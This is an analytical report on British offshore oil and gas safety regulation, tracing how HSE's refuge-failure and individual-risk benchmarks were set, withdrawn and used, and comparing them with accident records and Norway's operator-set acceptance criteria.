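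ASSURANCE gives some support to the idea that comparisons are more reliable than absolute figures. The six teams that estimated accident frequencies produced enormously different numbers, but they largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. All six put the catastrophic rupture of a road tanker among the least likely. Any of their rankings could have helped a company decide where to look first. The agreement did not extend to the seventh team, whose different method could produce a completely different ranking.

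A comparison of options can also be wrong if the model leaves out something that affects some options more than others. Designers of some new platforms tried to weaken explosions by enlarging the vents and lining up the main vessels so that gas could escape easily. Models that included only the larger equipment would have favoured these layouts. Later studies indicated that the changes might achieve little in large processing modules, because small pipes and cable trays affected the explosion so strongly.

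Brighton and colleagues recommended testing whether a conclusion still held when the assumptions changed. A company that had used a simple explosion model could try a higher pressure and see how much the risk rose. If the risk hardly changed, the company would not need a better model. If it rose past the limit, HSE and the company would know which assumption to argue about. The assessors found that, on the whole, companies' risk assessments did not seem designed to make such tests easy.

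## 1998 to 2006: the regulator withdraws the numerical benchmark

HSE's benchmark for refuge failure, 1 in 1,000 a year, stayed in its guidance to the Regulations for only a few years. Pape had said in 1992 that companies would eventually replace it with their own criteria. HSE removed the benchmark as part of an effort to make companies rely less on QRA, and by 2006 the law no longer required QRA.

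### Removing the figure and then the duty

Whewell gave no date for the removal, but the figure was in the first edition of the guidance, so HSE probably removed it in the second, published in 1998. HSE's offshore division was also telling companies, in meetings and at conferences, that it wanted safety cases to rely more on good engineering practice and qualitative assessment, which means judging risks without calculating them.

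Removing the figure changed little at first. The Regulations still required "suitable and sufficient" QRA of the refuge and the means of evacuation, so companies had to do the same calculation but no longer had an official figure to compare the result with. They also had to demonstrate that their risks were ALARP, and HSE had published little practical advice on how to do this. Many continued to use QRA in full, and Whewell thought they did so to be sure of complying.

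HSE then published the missing advice. The final version of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its main guide to decisions about risk, came out on 13 December 2001. Three shorter documents set out how inspectors should judge whether a company had reduced its risks to ALARP, and HSE also made them available to the industry. According to Whewell, HSE deliberately did not mention QRA in the three documents, to make clear that a company could demonstrate ALARP without using it as the main tool.

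The new advice put good practice first, meaning the precautions that competent companies already take against a well-understood hazard, often set out in codes and standards. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular for onshore chemical sites, quotes the 2001 guide's principle that a company's controls must at least meet authoritative good practice, "irrespective of situation based risk estimates".

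Suppose good practice is to fit an automatic shutdown valve to a certain kind of pipeline. A company calculates that without the valve its workers' individual risk is only 2 in 10,000 a year, and that fitting it would cost £20 million per death averted. If the calculation came first, the company could leave the valve out. Under HSE's principle, it has to fit the valve or something equally effective, and only then consider whether anything further is worth the cost. HSE was responding directly to companies that had used low results as a reason to do nothing.

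HSE had dropped its numerical limit for the refuge, but the 2001 guide kept the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker's individual risk.

The size of the risk also affected how much a company had to spend. In its onshore circular, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that companies should spend up to ten times the benefit when the risk was high. It admitted that it was still unclear how this multiple should change with risk. On those figures, a company just below the upper limit might have to spend £16.5 million per death averted, and one near the bottom of the middle band only £1.65 million. A fire wall costing £5 million per death averted would be compulsory for the first company and optional for the second, so someone still had to estimate roughly how dangerous each platform was.

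The last step was new Safety Case Regulations, which the government made on 9 November 2005 and which came into force on 6 April 2006. Under these Regulations, which HSE enforces, a duty holder must still show that it has evaluated its major accident risks, but it can choose how.

HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in March 2006 for its assessors and the industry, lists the changes. Safety cases no longer had to meet the specific QRA requirements or demonstrate that risks were ALARP. Duty holders instead had to demonstrate that they would comply with the relevant safety law. HSE wrote that this did not lower the standard, because general safety law still required them to reduce risks so far as was reasonably practicable. Assessors would still expect duty holders to consider a range of further measures, analyse the benefit of each and explain which ones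 they would carry out.

The new Regulations also replaced the safety case for a new platform's design with an earlier notification, which HSE would consider but not formally assess. The earlier date could help, since HSE could comment while the layout was still easy to change. But BP had found cheap ways to reduce the risk on Andrew at the design stage, and HSE would now review that stage less formally.

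### From impairment frequency to refuge integrity

In 2006 HSE published *Guidance on risk assessment for offshore installations* (Offshore Information Sheet 3/2006), which shifted the emphasis away from how often a refuge would fail and towards its integrity. HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges* explains that demonstrating integrity means showing the refuge will stay unimpaired long enough for people to take corrective action or plan an evacuation.

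The two tests are different in form. TRIF is a single sum over all accidents, which a company had to keep below the benchmark. To demonstrate integrity, a company compares how long the refuge would last in an accident, $L_i$, with how long people would need it, $N_i$:

$$L_i \geq N_i \quad \text{for each accident } i \text{ that the refuge has to withstand}$$

The second test has no sum, so good performance in one accident can't make up for poor performance in another. Take an invented platform with three possible accidents:

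| Accident | Frequency a year | How long the refuge lasts | How long people need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in the processing area | 4 in 1,000 | 90 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Fire from a gas riser | 3 in 10,000 | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Burning well blowout | 1 in 10,000 | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |

The refuge fails only in the two rarer accidents, so its TRIF is 4 in 10,000 a year, less than half the old benchmark. But it doesn't last long enough in either. To demonstrate integrity, the company would have to protect the refuge better, cut off the fuel sooner or get people out faster.

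An inspector can also check some of these figures more directly. The company can test how quickly air leaks into the refuge and time its crew in a drill. But neither the company nor HSE can check a TRIF of 4 in 10,000 a year by observation, because that would take thousands of years of operation.

However, no refuge can survive every accident, so the company has to decide which ones to include. If it leaves out the riser fire and the blowout as too unlikely, the refuge in the table passes easily. That decision depends on the same accident frequencies as before. Under the old benchmark, those frequencies were part of a total that HSE could compare with a published figure, but now they might appear only as a reason for leaving an accident out.

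A demonstration of integrity can also depend on equipment working when it is needed. Suppose the refuge has three ventilation ducts, each with a damper (a flap that closes to keep smoke out), and each damper has a 98% chance of closing. All three will close only about 94% of the time, so smoke will get in during roughly one fire in 17. A full calculation of TRIF should include this. A company that assumes the dampers will close could claim 90 minutes of protection without mentioning the chance that one fails.

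HSE dealt with this problem in another information sheet from 2006, which appears in *Fire, explosion and risk assessment*, its list of offshore guidance. The sheet covers how to test dampers so that their reliability and availability approach 100%, and how to keep the air pressure inside a refuge higher than outside for the required time. These are still numerical standards, but they apply to equipment that a company can test repeatedly.

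There is also no general limit on how often a refuge may fail, so refuge integrity can't do everything Cullen wanted his fixed point to do.

### Deciding how much to calculate

The 2006 guidance also set out a staged approach to risk assessment. A company starts with a qualitative assessment, in which people who know the installation describe how an accident could happen, what would prevent it and what more the company could do. If this doesn't settle the matter, the company moves to a semi-quantitative assessment, for example by putting each accident into a broad band for frequency and another for severity. The company uses full QRA only where the decision needs it.

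For example, a crew may not need any calculation to decide that a crane shouldn't lift heavy loads over a live gas pipe if another route is available. If there are several routes, each over different equipment, sorting them into risk bands may be enough to choose one. A proposal to bring a new gas riser up beside the accommodation might need full QRA, because the company would have to weigh rare but very severe fires against the cost of putting the riser elsewhere.

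In a passage of the guidance that Whewell quotes, HSE acknowledged that detailed QRA had helped the industry understand its risks. It thought this understanding was now mature enough for companies to concentrate on assessments that would add value, such as comparisons of ways to reduce risk. It also wanted managers to take back ownership of the assessments from contractors.

This approach is somewhat circular, because a company needs an idea of how large a risk is before it can decide how carefully to assess it. If a qualitative assessment overlooks a way for a fire to spread, full QRA may seem unnecessary even though it would have revealed the problem. HSE faced a similar difficulty onshore, where it wanted deeper analysis as risks approached the intolerable level. It developed quick methods that gave its assessors a rough, independent indication of the risk from accidents that could kill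 many people.

The onshore circular reduces an ALARP demonstration to two questions for the company: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The answer to the first is always a list of possible measures. The company may need numbers to answer the second, but a low overall risk is not a sufficient answer.

### The operators' framework

The operators' association, UKOOA, had been working on its own answer to the same problem. Terry's *The UKOOA Risk Based Decision Framework* describes a method that the consultancy AEA Technology developed for the association. UKOOA introduced the method at an HSE conference in 1998 and published it in May 1999, so the industry had started to rely less on a single number well before the law changed.

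The framework sorts decisions into three types. As a decision becomes more novel, uncertain or controversial, technical standards carry less weight, values carry more, and the person responsible should be more senior.

| Type | Typical features | What carries most weight | How to check the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing new, well-understood risks, established practice | Codes and standards, then good practice and engineering judgement | Mainly against codes and standards, with verification or peer review as judgement plays a larger part |
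| B | Some uncertainty or departure from standard practice, some transfer of risk between groups, significant costs | Engineering judgement and risk analysis, including QRA and cost-benefit analysis | Mainly by peer review and benchmarking against other companies |
| C | Very novel, large uncertainties, strong disagreement, or a perceived lowering of safety standards | Company values and the values of society | Mainly by consulting people inside and outside the company |

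These categories overlap, and Terry described the weights as only indicative. Most platform design decisions would be type A. Far fewer would need numerical risk analysis, and fewer still would depend on company or societal values.

Fitting a subsea isolation valve to an existing oil pipeline shows why a decision might not be type A. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), which replaced the UKOOA framework, points out that such a valve might make people on the platform safer but would endanger the divers who install it. A code may specify how to build the valve, but it won't necessarily determine whether the added safety on the platform justifies the risk to the divers. The company would have to estimate both risks and decide how to weigh them.

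The operator that wanted fewer support boats faced something closer to a type C decision. Its workers objected that the change would reduce safety, and it traded a lower risk of collisions for a higher risk of a failed rescue. Under the framework, a senior manager should have made the decision after consulting the workers, but could still have disagreed with them and cut the number of boats.

The best argument for the framework is that an upper limit rarely helps with individual decisions. Oil & Gas UK explained that most decisions affect only a small part of an installation's total risk. Suppose a worker's individual risk is 4 in 10,000 a year, and a fire wall would reduce it to 3.8 in 10,000. The risk is well below the upper limit with or without the wall, so the limit doesn't help the company decide whether to build it. The company needs to know whether the wall is good practice and, if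 it isn't, whether its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The framework allowed a company and an inspector to argue about how the company had reached its decision, as well as whether its TRIF was 0.8 or 1.2 in 1,000. The inspector could ask whether the company had classified the decision correctly, followed the relevant codes and consulted the people affected. Much would depend on the classification, because a company that treated an unusual design as type A could justify it by citing a code never meant for that design. Terry conceded that decisions don't always fall neatly into one type and thought companies should record their reasons for choosing one.

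The framework also did little to make companies' decisions more alike. Terry said that it supported a consistent process but "not necessarily" consistent decisions, because decisions depended on context, and that users should feel free to modify it to suit their company's culture. Two companies could therefore follow it on similar platforms and reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of fire wall. A TRIF limit had also allowed different designs, but it had given companies the same nominal target.

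### Correcting a misused number or giving up a yardstick

Withdrawing the benchmark looks sensible if companies had been using it mainly as a pass mark. This was essentially Whewell's view, and companies' use of low results to resist improvements supports it. By putting good practice first, HSE also made compulsory some precautions that a company might previously have avoided with a favourable calculation.

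The change may also have helped workers engage with safety cases. Whewell wrote that consultants' complex calculations had undermined the safety case as a practical document that workers could understand and contribute to. Under HSE's 2006 principles, the safety case should show how the duty holder consulted safety representatives. A representative without training in QRA might struggle to challenge a TRIF of 6 in 10,000, but could reasonably dispute a claim that everyone would reach the refuge in ten minutes.

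The other reading is that HSE gave up a common benchmark, which lets someone outside the company judge every platform by the same test. A regulator could also average the results to see whether the industry was improving, which it can't do with 150 separate arguments that a refuge would last long enough. Judging those arguments also takes more expertise than comparing two numbers, so Parliament, workers and the public would have to rely more on HSE's judgement.

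Outsiders had never been able to make much use of the benchmark, because most safety cases were confidential and companies calculated TRIF in different ways. The main loss was the chance to improve it. HSE could have kept TRIF as a figure for companies to report, with standard definitions and assumptions, while making clear that a low figure did not excuse them from good practice. Standard assumptions would have made platforms easier to compare, but they would also have made the calculation less faithful to each platform, which was already one of Whewell's complaints.

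Operators broadly supported the change. BP had warned in 1992 against relying on QRA to judge whether risks were tolerable, and Terry, describing UKOOA's framework, wrote that such analyses were general indicators that "should not be applied in the specific". Whewell reported that the industry had begun to question how companies used QRA and later welcomed the staged approach as more pragmatic. He added that it was more cost-effective for companies and reduced the number of complex disputes with HSE. Operators and HSE therefore both had practical reasons to like the change, so their agreement is only limited evidence that it was good for workers.

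The unions' position is less clear. UKOOA's consultants sought views on the framework from safety representatives and the Inter Union Offshore Oil Committee, but Terry does not report those views, so the consultation isn't evidence that the unions supported dropping the benchmark. Among academics, Whyte argued in 1999 that the regulatory regime was gradually deteriorating. That fits the second reading, but it was a much broader criticism of how HSE regulated the industry. Schofield's 1998 paper on combining QRA with basic principles of engineering safety was closer to HSE's reasoning.

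HSE seems to have been right to stop treating one uncertain calculation as a test of safety, but it did not replace the benchmark with anything that made platforms as easy to compare. Its later circular on normally unattended platforms still relied on the old figure, but a company that had demonstrated only the integrity of its refuge would have had no temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF) for an inspector to check.

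## 2006 to 2026: the criteria in use today and the accident record

British law changed again in July 2015. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and the European Union responded by requiring its members to adopt safety cases. In *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, a review of the resulting British Regulations, Burger (2019) wrote that the European Commission had used the British system as a template for many of its proposals. Britain therefore had fairly little to change.

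Each installation still needs an accepted safety case. HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator now assess the cases jointly as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. The company must also consider major environmental damage and write a corporate policy on preventing major accidents.

The definition of a major accident has widened too, as the safety consultants Thompson and Taylor explain in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018). A fire used to count only if it killed or seriously injured someone. Since 2015 it also counts if it had a significant potential to do so, and the company has to judge this as if people were on board, even on a normally unattended platform.

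### The figures in use

HSE still lists its 2006 guidance on risk assessment as guidance for safety cases, so the emphasis is still on showing that a refuge would last long enough. But two of the old limits remain, both 1 in 1,000 a year. One is the upper limit for a worker's individual risk, which Oil & Gas UK repeated in its 2014 guidance as a minimum that companies must meet before they turn to ALARP. The other is the limit for TRIF, which HSE calls the generally accepted threshold in its circular on normally unattended installations. Oil & Gas UK mentioned impairment frequency only as a criterion that companies can use, gave no number, and noted that operators often set their own criteria.

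The 2014 guidance also tightened how companies should interpret the limit, saying that the margin between the calculated risk and the limit must "significantly exceed" any uncertainty in the assessment. Suppose a company calculates an individual risk of 0.8 in 1,000 but thinks the answer could be wrong by a factor of two. The true risk could be 1.6 in 1,000, which is over the limit, so the company hasn't shown that the risk is tolerable. It would need a result well below 0.5 in 1,000. This is a good way to deal with analysts adjusting results to fall just under the limit, but the guidance isn't mandatory and the company still estimates its own uncertainty.

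Oil & Gas UK also ruled out an argument called reverse ALARP, which becomes more tempting as platforms age. If a broken fire pump would cost £2 million to repair, and a working one averts 0.02 expected deaths a year, the repair costs £5 million per death averted on a platform with twenty years left, but £33 million on one with three. A company could use the second figure to argue for leaving the pump broken. The guidance rejects this because the company originally thought the pump worth installing, so keeping it working is good practice. It also warns against using industry-average failure rates for old equipment in poor condition.

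In one of the guidance's worked examples, a company wants to connect a new well to a platform and has to decide whether to fit a subsea isolation valve. The individual risk on the platform is 3 in 10,000 a year and the new pipeline adds 0.4 in 10,000, so the total stays far below the limit with or without the valve. Good practice doesn't decide the matter, since similar pipelines exist both with and without valves. The company then finds that flames from a burst riser could reach the underside of the refuge and the nearby lifeboats, and its QRA and cost-benefit analysis show that the valve is worth fitting.

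The regulator's acceptance of a safety case lasts for the life of the installation. The duty holder must keep the case up to date, submit material changes and thoroughly review the whole case at least every five years. *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (Offshore Major Accident Regulator, 2019) describes this review as a systematic examination of the case's basic assumptions. The duty holder sends the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing the review. The regulator acknowledges receipt and considers whether to inspect, but it does not assess or accept the review.

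Under the guide, fire and explosion specialists should look for a revised QRA and for changes in the number of people on board or in the assumptions behind risk reduction measures. These are the right checks for finding drift in the calculations, but inspectors will make them only in the reviews they choose to examine.

### Whether the refuge would work

A refuge designed to last an hour may not last that long in a fire, because door seals wear and dampers stick. Companies can check for this with a pressure test, but the industry took a long time to agree on a method. The first edition of the Energy Institute's *Guidance on integrity testing for offshore installation temporary refuges*, which set out a standard way to measure air leakage and report the result, came out in 2017, 25 years after HSE had asked for at least an hour's protection. Companies had tested refuges before then, but a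 common method makes it easier to compare results between refuges and over time.

Heat is harder to check. HSE commissioned a model that estimates how long people in a refuge could stand the heat of a fire outside and still make rational decisions about evacuating. The model treats heat as flowing in one direction through the wall and calculates a single temperature for all the air inside, which the researchers called an extensive simplification. They recommended it for comparing design changes, such as extra insulation or less air leakage. It would be unwise to rely on the model to show that a refuge lasts 61 minutes rather than 59.

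The refuge also depends on equipment elsewhere on the platform. In May 2025 HSE raised concerns about active fire protection, meaning systems such as water sprays that must start up in a fire. It had already taken enforcement action, according to the minutes of OMAHAC, a committee where regulators, companies and unions meet (*Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee*, 2025). By November HSE was preparing to send every duty holder a questionnaire and use the answers to choose installations to inspect in 2026 (Wilson, *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee (OMAHAC)*, 2025).

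An invented example shows how much a fault in these systems could raise the risk. Suppose a platform has a serious processing fire 4 times in 1,000 years, and the refuge has a 50% chance of failing if the water sprays don't start. If the sprays work 98% of the time, such fires add 0.004 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 4 in 100,000 a year, to TRIF. If corrosion has cut the sprays' reliability to 80%, the fires add 4 in 10,000 a year, which is ten times as much, but the figures in the safety case haven't changed.

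Inspection results suggest that gaps between the case and the platform are common. HSE's inspectors gave 332 scores on particular topics in 2021, of which 26% were poor or worse, according to HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022). In 2024 they gave 477 scores, of which 30% were poor or worse. Moore (2025), who summarised the later figures in *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*, added that inspectors found 616 breaches at 102 installations, most often in maintenance. These percentages probably overstate how bad the industry is as a whole, because HSE inspects hazardous installations and poor performers more often. They also cover every inspection topic, so they don't show what proportion of refuges would fail.

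### Deaths and hydrocarbon releases

Few people now die in accidents on British offshore installations. HSE recorded no deaths in 2024 and two in the previous decade, according to Moore. It counted eight in the ten years to 2014/15, according to the trade publication Oil and Gas Advancement. Of the four people who died between 2012 and 2021, one fell from a height, one was doing routine maintenance on a lifeboat, one drowned or was asphyxiated, and the fourth was trapped when something collapsed. HSE didn't attribute any of these deaths to fire or explosion. Its figures exclude helicopter flights to and from the platforms, which the aviation regulator covers.

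Oil and gas leaks are much more frequent than deaths, so they give an earlier warning. HSE grades them as minor, significant or major, using definitions agreed with the industry. The table covers leaks from wells and processing equipment and excludes most spills of diesel, helicopter fuel and the like.

| Severity | 2012 to 2016 | 2017 to 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 262 | 226 | −14% |
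| Significant | 172 | 119 | −31% |
| Major | 22 | 11 | −50% |

The improvement was greater for more serious leaks. However, HSE also calculates releases per unit of oil and gas produced, and that rate was exactly the same in 2021 as in 2012. Production is probably the wrong thing to divide by, because a flange can leak whether the platform is producing a lot of oil or a little. Leaks per installation did fall, since the number of installations hardly changed, from about 332 in 2014/15 to over 340 in HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025*.

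The trend since then is less clear. According to HSE's *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025), HSE warned the industry in 2018 that its safety performance was stagnating. In May 2025 HSE again thought that performance on hydrocarbon releases was getting worse or had at best reached a plateau, but by November it saw an improvement. There were 92 releases in 2024. For 2025, the quarterly figures add up to 67 in the *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) from Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), as the operators' association is now called.

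That is an apparent fall of more than a quarter, but nearly all of it was in the less serious releases. Releases that have to be reported under Britain's ordinary accident rules, broadly because they could have hurt someone, went from 57 to 56, while those reportable only under arrangements that came from the European directive went from 35 to 11. The 2025 figures are also unvalidated, and HSE had earlier found that some duty holders were failing to report releases correctly.

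Major releases have become so rare that the classification of a single release can decide whether a year counts as having none. OEUK's *Health & Safety* reported that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without a major release, whereas HSE's provisional table lists one in 2021. HSE told the advisory committee that some gas releases had received a lower grade because of their location or potential to escalate. This is a reasonable way to grade a leak, but a year with no major releases may still include some large leaks.

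### Recent near misses

In April 2025 Shell's new Penguins production vessel released 95.3 kg of gas, less than three months after starting up. That is more than three times the 30 kg of condensate that probably caused the first explosion on Piper Alpha, although the conditions were different. Nobody was hurt, and the operators shut the vessel down immediately. HSE blamed "unsuitable plant design" and ordered improvements, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Shell advised to change ‘unsuitable’ North Sea platform design* (2026).

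The only major release in OEUK's quarterly figures for January 2025 to March 2026 was on 22 February 2026, when 500 kg of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. Two weeks earlier, a production vessel lost 1,050 kg of hydraulic oil, but HSE graded that release as minor, so quantity alone doesn't determine the grade. Piper B also had a significant leak of oil and gas in January. By late April the platform was in shutdown, and The Chemical Engineer reported that the platform's operator had received a third warning over emergency valve failures.

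HSE said in November 2025 that 60 to 65% of releases involved the condition of the plant. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), published a month later, named isolation failures as another main cause. Isolation means safely separating equipment from the rest of the plant while people work on it. The Piper Alpha disaster began with an isolation failure, and HSE warned that many of the recent releases could also have led to a major accident if they had ignited.

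### What the record can test

The refuge benchmark implies a certain number of failures across the industry. If $N$ refuges each fail independently with an average frequency of $f$ a year, then over $T$ years the expected number of failures, $\lambda$, and the chance of seeing none are:

$$\lambda = N f T \qquad\qquad P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda}$$

If 100 manned installations operated exactly at the limit for 30 years, the expected number of failures would be 3, with a 5% chance of none. The real number of refuges is higher, as HSE counted 236 production installations in 2014/15. That total rightly includes normally unattended installations, because TRIF applies to them too. The table compares the two counts over 30 years.

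| Average TRIF a year | Expected failures, 100 installations | Chance of none | Expected failures, 236 installations | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 | 5% | 7.1 | 0.1% |
| 4 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 30% | 2.8 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 4 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 89% | 0.3 | 75% |

We don't know for certain that no refuge has failed in the past two decades. The death figures rule out another Piper Alpha in that time, but smoke could have filled a refuge without killing anyone if people got out in time or the platform was empty. HSE's annual statistics would not list such an event separately, because they sort dangerous incidents into hydrocarbon releases, wells, pipelines and "other".

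If no refuge has failed, the average TRIF was almost certainly below the limit, but the record is weak evidence about individual platforms. If 24 of the 236 had a TRIF of 4 in 1,000, four times the limit, and the rest had a TRIF of zero, there would still be a 6% chance of no failures in 30 years. The record is even less useful for checking the low figures that some companies calculated. BP put the TRIF of its Andrew design below 4 in 100,000, but 30 years without a failure would not be surprising even if every platform in the North Sea had a TRIF several times higher than that.

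The number of major releases suggests roughly why the limit was fairly easy to meet. There were 33 between 2012 and 2021, or about one per installation every hundred years. For these alone to raise the average TRIF to 1 in 1,000 a year, one in ten would have had to ignite and then impair the refuge.

We can test the limit on individual risk in a similar way. HSE's injury rates imply that offshore workers put in about 290,000 full-time years between 2012 and 2021. If they had all been at the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, we would expect about 290 deaths, but there were four. This does not prove that the risk was below the limit, because the deaths could be concentrated in rare disasters. If nearly all the risk came from disasters the size of Piper Alpha, 290 expected deaths would mean 1.7 expected disasters, and there would be an 18% chance of getting through the decade without one. Over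 twenty years at the same level of employment, that chance falls to 3%.

So the average offshore worker's risk has very probably been below the upper limit since the mid-2000s. But HSE had refused to apply the limit to averages, and the risk to a drilling crew on an old platform could have been well above it without affecting these totals much.

### Paperwork or protection

Major accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases work, so reviewers have mostly asked the people who use them. Burger's review for HSE combined online surveys of duty holders, safety representatives and regulators with workshops and interviews. Most respondents thought a safety case was the most effective way to control major accident hazards offshore, and Burger concluded that the regime was still fit for purpose.

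They were less impressed by the 2015 changes. Many saw only minimal improvements over the previous regulations, and many duty holders thought the new corporate policy had little value in Britain. Moving 320 installations to the new rules cost the industry about £43 million, or £134,000 per installation, excluding the regulator's charges.

Thompson and Taylor were much more critical of safety cases. They described documents of 800 to 1,000 pages that satisfied the regulator but that most of the workforce did not read. The number of regulations grew from 17 to 41 between 1992 and 2015. A safety case had to be self-contained and cover matters such as windows, lavatories and washbasins, which have little to do with explosions. Each of HSE's specialists also wanted enough detail to assess their own subject. Thompson and Taylor thought this encouraged box-ticking, which they called "at best ill-advised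 and at worst dangerous".

This complaint is more serious for a safety case than for most long documents, because workers are well placed to notice when one of the case's assumptions is no longer true. A technician who sees a damper take a minute to close can recognise the problem only if they know that the case relies on it closing within a few seconds. Some workers may also be reluctant to speak up. The offshore union RMT told the advisory committee in 2025 that its members were afraid to raise concerns, and that some safety representatives were no longer invited to meetings after asking questions.

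The two assessments disagree less than they seem to. Thompson and Taylor wanted to keep safety cases, but with a shorter core document that linked to the technical detail. They wrote that people widely accept that preparing a safety case during design reduces the risk of a major accident. Burger's respondents complained that safety cases kept growing and were becoming less usable. Both assessments are limited as evidence, because HSE was reviewing its own regime by consulting people who had built their careers around it, and Thompson and Taylor gave no figures for how many workers read their safety case. But they were consultants criticising a product that consultants are paid to write, which makes their view more credible.

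Good analysis can also fail to prevent an accident when nobody acts on it. A source involved in designing Shell's Penguins vessel told The Chemical Engineer that a 2018 hazard study had found the open drains could increase the risk of a gas release and had recommended changing them. Shell did not deny this. Seven years after the study, HSE's inspectors found fault with the same part of the design, but by then gas had escaped.

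## Norway from 1981: operators required to set their own limits

Norway is the closest comparison with Britain. Companies there work in the same sea with similar platforms, and since the early 1990s the law has explicitly required them to set their own risk limits. The Norwegian regulator also kept some numerical limits, which allows a rough comparison between the limits companies chose and those the regulator imposed.

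### The cut-off of 1981

In 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating rig used as accommodation, capsized in the Norwegian sector and killed 123 people. The following year the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which then regulated offshore safety, published guidelines for assessing new platform designs. These guidelines introduced risk analysis into the design of new platforms, according to *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* (Vinnem, 2021), a report on whether the regulator should change its rules on limits. They also allowed designers to disregard any type of accident with a probability below 1 in 10,000 a year.

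Cox described how designers sorted accidents into those the platform had to survive without serious loss and those too extreme to withstand. The second group could have a total frequency of roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, which fits the cut-off if there are about ten types of accident.

Suppose fires from gas risers would destroy the accommodation 3 times in 10,000 years. The designers can't disregard them, so they add a fire wall that fails in a quarter of these fires. This lowers the frequency to 0.75 times in 10,000 years, and they don't have to reduce it further. But the result depends on what counts as a type of accident. If the remaining frequency were 1.6 times in 10,000 years, an analyst could treat the fires from two risers as separate types, each at 0.8 times in 10,000 years, and pass without a better wall. The limit on the total makes this harder to do repeatedly.

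The total of 1 in 1,000 matches HSE's 1992 refuge benchmark, which could plausibly have come from Norway. Vinnem recalls that people nicknamed the British safety case rules "Lex Ognedal", after Magne Ognedal of the Norwegian regulator, because the rules adopted so many Norwegian principles. But that doesn't show that HSE copied the number.

Cox illustrated the effect of the guidelines with two platforms. Statfjord A, designed before them, was roughly square, with a cluttered layout and conventional lifeboats. Gullfaks A, designed afterwards, was long enough to keep the accommodation away from the hazardous areas. It had straight escape routes on several levels, blast-resistant fire walls and lifeboats that drop freely into the sea. Designers had probably learned other things between the two projects, so the guidelines may not explain all the differences.

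### Handing the choice to operators

By 1990 the Directorate was rewriting its rules, and Ingrid Aarstad, who worked there, explained the thinking at a conference on the lessons of Piper Alpha. In *The Norwegian Regulations Concerning Risk Assessment and Their Implications in Emergency Planning*, Aarstad (1990) wrote that the difference between platforms built before and after 1981 was very clear, but that companies did not always use risk analysis well. Analysts could fake an analysis or treat it as a "mathematical game". Some operators had ordered one only to satisfy the authorities, not to help them make a decision.

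The new rules therefore made each operator responsible for choosing suitable methods, defining its own acceptance criteria and checking that the assumptions behind an analysis were true on the platform. Aarstad admitted that letting operators define the criteria might seem naive, but replied that they would have no choice about the minimum level of safety, because it was the authorities' job to express what society would accept. More detailed regulations would set those minimums for particular areas or subjects. The operators' criteria would mostly cover rare, severe accidents across the whole installation, and operators would also have to reduce the remaining risk as far as reasonably practicable.

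Vinnem dates the resulting regulations to 1991. Ten years later the Directorate merged its 14 sets of regulations into four, but the duty to set criteria stayed practically the same. It is now in section 9 of the Management Regulations. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* gives the current wording, last changed in January 2018. The operator "shall set acceptance criteria" for four things:

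- risk to everyone on the installation, and to groups of workers who are particularly exposed
- loss of the main safety functions, which include the main structure and the escape routes
- acute pollution
- damage to third parties

The accompanying guidance defines each criterion as an upper limit on acceptable risk. A company must consider reducing the risk further even when it is within the limit. It also can't use a risk calculation to avoid a specific legal requirement. For example, Norway's petroleum rules require free-fall lifeboats on all installations, so a company can't argue that its risk is low enough to do without them.

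Norwegian operators face less formal scrutiny of their criteria than British operators, who need HSE to accept their safety cases. Vinnem writes that the plan for developing a field is the only document the Norwegian authorities approve, and that they only consent to later steps. An expert group that included Vinnem reported in 2013 that neither the rules nor the regulator's practice provided for explicit approval of risk analyses. The group suggested that the handling of major accident risk might be the regime's critical weakness.

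### One limit for almost every operator

Norwegian companies usually express risk to workers as a fatal accident rate (FAR), the number of deaths per 100 million hours spent on board, including time off duty. Vinnem found that almost all of them had chosen a FAR of 10 as the limit for the average worker. The table converts the figures to individual risk for someone who spends half the year offshore, or 4,380 hours.

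| Figure | FAR | Individual risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all operators' limit for the average worker | 10 | 4.4 in 10,000 |
| Most operators' limit for the most exposed group | 20 | 8.8 in 10,000 |
| One operator's limit for the most exposed group | 25 | 11 in 10,000 |
| Estimated actual risk on production installations | just over 1 | about 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Estimated actual risk on mobile drilling rigs | just over 2 | about 0.9 in 10,000 |

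On this basis, the limits for the most exposed workers are very close to HSE's upper limit of 10 in 10,000. Someone who spends less of the year offshore would have a lower individual risk at the same FAR.

The Norwegian regulator left the limit for workers to the companies, and they still ended up with nearly identical figures. This complicates the explanation that companies in Britain agreed on a limit because HSE had published one. International companies may have brought HSE's figure to Norway, or operators may have copied each other. In its guidance, the regulator also asks operators in the same area to cooperate so that their criteria are comparable.

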